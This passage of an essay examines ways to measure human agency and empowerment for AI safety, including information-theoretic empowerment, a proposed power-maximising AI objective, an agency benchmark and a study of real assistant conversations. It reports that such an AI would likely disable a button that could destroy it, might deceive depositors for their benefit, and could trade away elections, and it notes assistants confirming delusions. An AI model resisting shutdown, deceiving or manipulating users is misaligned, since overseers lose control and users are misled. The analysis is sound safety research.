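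Humanity as a whole can sometimes meet this definition too. In 1959 the World Health Assembly, made up of the world's governments, set the goal of eradicating smallpox, and in 1980 it declared the disease gone. But humanity has no regular procedure for choosing goals, and Chin and colleagues mention the objection that people cannot lose control they never had. They reply, in effect, that control has degrees and levels, and that one group may keep control that another loses. They also think people have long been losing control in this sense, with or without advanced AI. That seems correct, but it means a rule against any loss of control would forbid much of ordinary life. Someone would also have to decide which goals the rule protects, and whose.

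### Counting what a person can bring about

Information theory offers a measure that doesn't mention goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 under the name *empowerment*. It is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world, or roughly how much the person could determine about what happens next. If *A* is the action and *S* the later state, then

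empowerment = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)].

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the later state before the person's action is known, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The maximum is over all the ways the person could assign probabilities to their actions.

Suppose a woman can take any of eight actions, each of which leads with certainty to a different outcome. If she is equally likely to take any of them, seeing her choice removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of an observer's uncertainty about the outcome, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If she instead lives in comfortable confinement, where her day ends the same way whatever she does, there is only one outcome and her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A survival floor treats the two cases as equal because she is alive in both.

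The formula also handles choices that have no effect. If a guard picks one of eight possible outcomes at random, the observer has 3 bits of uncertainty both before and after seeing her action, so her empowerment is again 0. If she has two options and the guard respects her choice 90% of the time, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

The result depends heavily on which outcomes count as different, however. If ballots marked for different parties count as different outcomes, a voter choosing between two parties has 1 bit, even if officials burn the ballots. If only the resulting government counts, a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding a close national election gives her less than a hundred-millionth of a bit, hardly more than she would have under a dictator. All the voters together have 1 bit, because they can choose either party, while the dictator's subjects together have none. So the measure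 can capture the value of an election only if it is applied to the group.

### An AI that maximises human power

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have tried to turn a measure of this kind into an objective for AI. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they propose a system that tries to make people able to achieve whatever they might want, without trying to learn what they want.

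For each possible goal *g*, the system estimates the probability *V*(*g*) that the person would reach it if they tried. With the settings Heitzig and Potham prefer, the person's power in bits is

log₂ of the sum of *V*(*g*)² over all possible goals.

Eight goals that a person can reach with certainty again give 3 bits, and a fixed outcome that the person can't influence gives 0. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliability. If chance alone picks one of eight outcomes, each has a probability of 1/8, the squares add up to 8 × 1/64 = 1/8, and the person's power is −3 bits. The formula therefore gives arbitrary rule a lower score than predictable confinement, while Klyubin's measure gives both 0.

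Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door kept a person from the place they wanted to reach. The AI did not know the person's goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. This is a proof of concept with one simulated human, and Heitzig and Potham say the approach still needs testing with real people in large environments.

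*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) works out how such a system would probably behave. Much of this behavior is what people would want from an assistant. Because the system expects people to make mistakes, it would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In one simple model, where the person errs 10% of the time, it acts after an order and one confirmation. It would also make binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better if they know what the system will do.

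But the system would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, unless pausing seemed likely to harm people too much. An AI that maximised this measure of human power could therefore take away one of the most important powers people have over it.

It might also deceive people about one another. Suppose depositors are about to rush to a bank because each expects the others to. An AI that falsely told each one that the others were calm could save the bank, and every depositor would have more options the next day. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for such false beliefs. They also have the AI maximise the measure only "softly", favouring actions with higher scores without always taking the highest, because they expect the formula to miss some aspects of power.

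### Trivial options

A prisoner who can choose among 1,024 films has 10 bits of empowerment by Klyubin's measure, if each film counts as a separate outcome, while someone choosing among eight careers has only 3. Heitzig and Potham criticise the measure because it ignores goals and because an AI maximising it would offer people as many options as possible. Their own system would stop adding options at some point, because people with too many are more likely to pick the wrong one.

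That limits the number of options without specifying which ones should be included. Heitzig and Potham's formula treats all goals alike, so watching a particular film can count for as much as repealing a law. Since one vote gives an individual so little power, an AI that added up individual scores could abolish elections and offset the loss by offering slightly more films. Heitzig and Potham mention that the formula could include the power of groups, which would help. Someone could also exclude trivial goals, but they would then be deciding which of other people's goals matter, which the measure was meant to avoid.

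### One person's gain as another's loss

An assistant that empowers its user can disempower somebody else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts, and there was no significant change in the rest. Across all 106, the user earned less reward and the bystander more. Adding the bystander to the sum is therefore only a partial remedy. The figures don't measure how common the problem is, because they cover only layouts where it had already appeared.

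Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people who have little power. In its simplest setting, their 2025 formula assigns a person with *W* bits a penalty of 2 to the power of −*W*, and the AI tries to reduce the total. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so each adds 0.5 and the total is 1. If the AI takes away one person's last choice, that person has 0 bits and a penalty of 1, so the total stays above 1 however much the other person gains.

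With three people, the protection fails. Their total starts at 1.5. If the AI confines one of them and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the total falls to 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. A stricter setting prevents this trade. By a rule in the 2026 paper, the setting would have to be about 33, compared with 1 in the simplest version, to protect one person's last choice against any gains to the other eight billion. An AI with that setting would give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful people alive. Heitzig and Potham accept that some of their requirements may look extreme and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights.

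The formula also needs a list of the people it covers, and people will probably disagree about who counts as human. Children and people not yet born are also difficult to account for, because someone has to guess what they might want.

### Delegation that people choose

A man who lets an AI manage his pension makes fewer financial decisions than he used to. Counting his decisions would show a loss of agency, although he may have exactly the arrangement he wants. Measuring what he *could* do gives a better answer. If he can dismiss the AI tomorrow and choose his own shares, he has kept the power he isn't using. Chin and colleagues' emphasis on resetting goals supports this approach.

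People can lose the ability to take a decision back while keeping the legal right to do so. Someone who hands over his investments may no longer understand them after twenty years, and there may be no human advisers left to hire. Some people also give up options deliberately, as when they marry or join a monastery. An AI that refused to let anyone do this would protect their future choices by overriding a present one. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to hesitate over irreversible orders but eventually obey, since otherwise the person would never have had the choice.

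These failures matter most if the goal is for an AI to maximise agency. Protecting agency may require less precision. Constitutions have protected liberty for centuries without measuring it, by requiring regular elections or letting courts free prisoners. Similar rules for AI could require that a named group of people can reverse a specific decision and has recently demonstrated this. Such rules leave gaps, and an AI could follow their wording while making them useless, but people can usually check basic facts such as whether an election took place. The lack of a good formula for agency is therefore a weak reason to protect only survival.

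### What current assistants do

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistants for six behaviours that support users' agency. They used one AI model to write and screen thousands of imaginary user requests, and kept 500 for each behaviour. They then gave the resulting 3,000 requests to 25 models, and another AI model scored the replies by deducting points for listed faults.

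| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Has an odd value, such as a liking for palindromes, that conflicts with a benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
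| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance with a problem but not for the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, say, a partner or a financial adviser | 33.0% |

Scores differed widely between developers. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on deferring important decisions, while xAI's averaged 17.8%. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5, date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

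Whether a high score is good depends on what agency means. A model scores well on important decisions if it declines to make them, even when the user has asked it to decide and explained why. Some users would see that as respect and others as a refusal to help. Similarly, a friend who told someone to take the money and forget the palindromes might be giving good advice.

Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to judge 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, each person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The AI scorer's agreement with the average human was 0.58. The raters were paid online workers, and some of their disagreement may have come from haste or a lack of relevant knowledge. Still, they would probably have disagreed much less about whether somebody was alive. Sturgeon and colleagues call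 the benchmark a diagnostic tool and warn developers not to train models to maximise the scores.

### What happens in real conversations

Measuring how often people lose agency requires data from real users rather than imaginary ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

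The study defines people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality if Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

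That was the most common severe problem, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At the first rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with the most common severe problem alone. Moderate or severe problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software.

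The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something that went against their values, such as sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. The method would also miss the most complete changes, since someone whose values an AI has thoroughly altered would not regret acting on them. The classifiers also add some error. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

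Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many had noticed. User approval is therefore a poor test of agency, and training a model to earn more of it could make disempowerment more common. In a separate experiment with 360 artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to judge responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers.

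Sharma and colleagues don't count all dependence as disempowerment. A driver who uses satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars has lost a skill but, in their view, has not been disempowered. Someone who willingly defers to another person hasn't been disempowered either, unless this leads to false beliefs or actions that conflict with their values. They also think immediate safety should come before empowerment when a user is in acute crisis.

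Their definition differs from the ones that count options. They hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. The woman in comfortable confinement could therefore have 0 bits of empowerment and no situational disempowerment. The depositors whom an AI deceived for their own good would have gained options but become more disempowered. Neither definition is simply mistaken, since one concerns what people are able to do and the other concerns whether they understand their situation and act for their own reasons. A safeguard that used only one definition would miss failures that the other would reveal.

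Neither study separates a model's concern for human life from its concern for human choice. A model might decline to decide whether someone should leave their job because it respects their choice, because it fears they will come to harm, or because training rewarded caution. Researchers could separate these explanations by offering a model pairs of plans that carry the same risk to life, where people can later reverse only one of the plans. A model concerned only with survival would have no reason to prefer the reversible plan. The test would have to include real tasks as well as questions, because a model may describe a preference that it doesn't act on.

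### From one conversation to a society

Even perfect scores on tests like these would not show that a society was keeping control of its affairs. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own, and they distinguish what they measured from the lasting, structural loss that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. For example, a pensioner could get honest, respectful answers from her assistant every day while the ministry that sets her pension replaced its last human official. She would then have no official to persuade, although the transcripts of her conversations would contain no fault.

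Small effects can also add up when many people use the same system. Suppose 40 million people vote in a referendum that one side would win by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of 400,000. Half of the voters on each side consult the same assistant, which leans slightly towards the losing side and changes the minds of 3% of the winning side's supporters who use it. About 300,000 people switch, and the other side wins by about 200,000. The assistant changed no votes in 97% of its conversations with those supporters, and a reviewer might not flag the rest. If people had used many unrelated assistants with different leanings, most of the effect would have cancelled out, even if the individual conversations had looked just as bad.

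Conversely, a high rate of bad conversations would be worrying without proving that a society had lost control. Plenty of people take poor advice from friends and newspapers, and their countries still govern themselves, because opponents argue back and voters can change their minds at the next election.

To find out whether people have lost agency, somebody would have to examine the institutions. They could count how often people who challenge an automated decision get it changed, or have a hospital run for a week without its scheduling system and see whether the staff can cope. Such checks test whether people can take decisions back from automated systems, and they don't require agreement on a definition of agency. But a hospital might manage for a week by borrowing experienced staff from its neighbours, which wouldn't work if every hospital lost its system at once.
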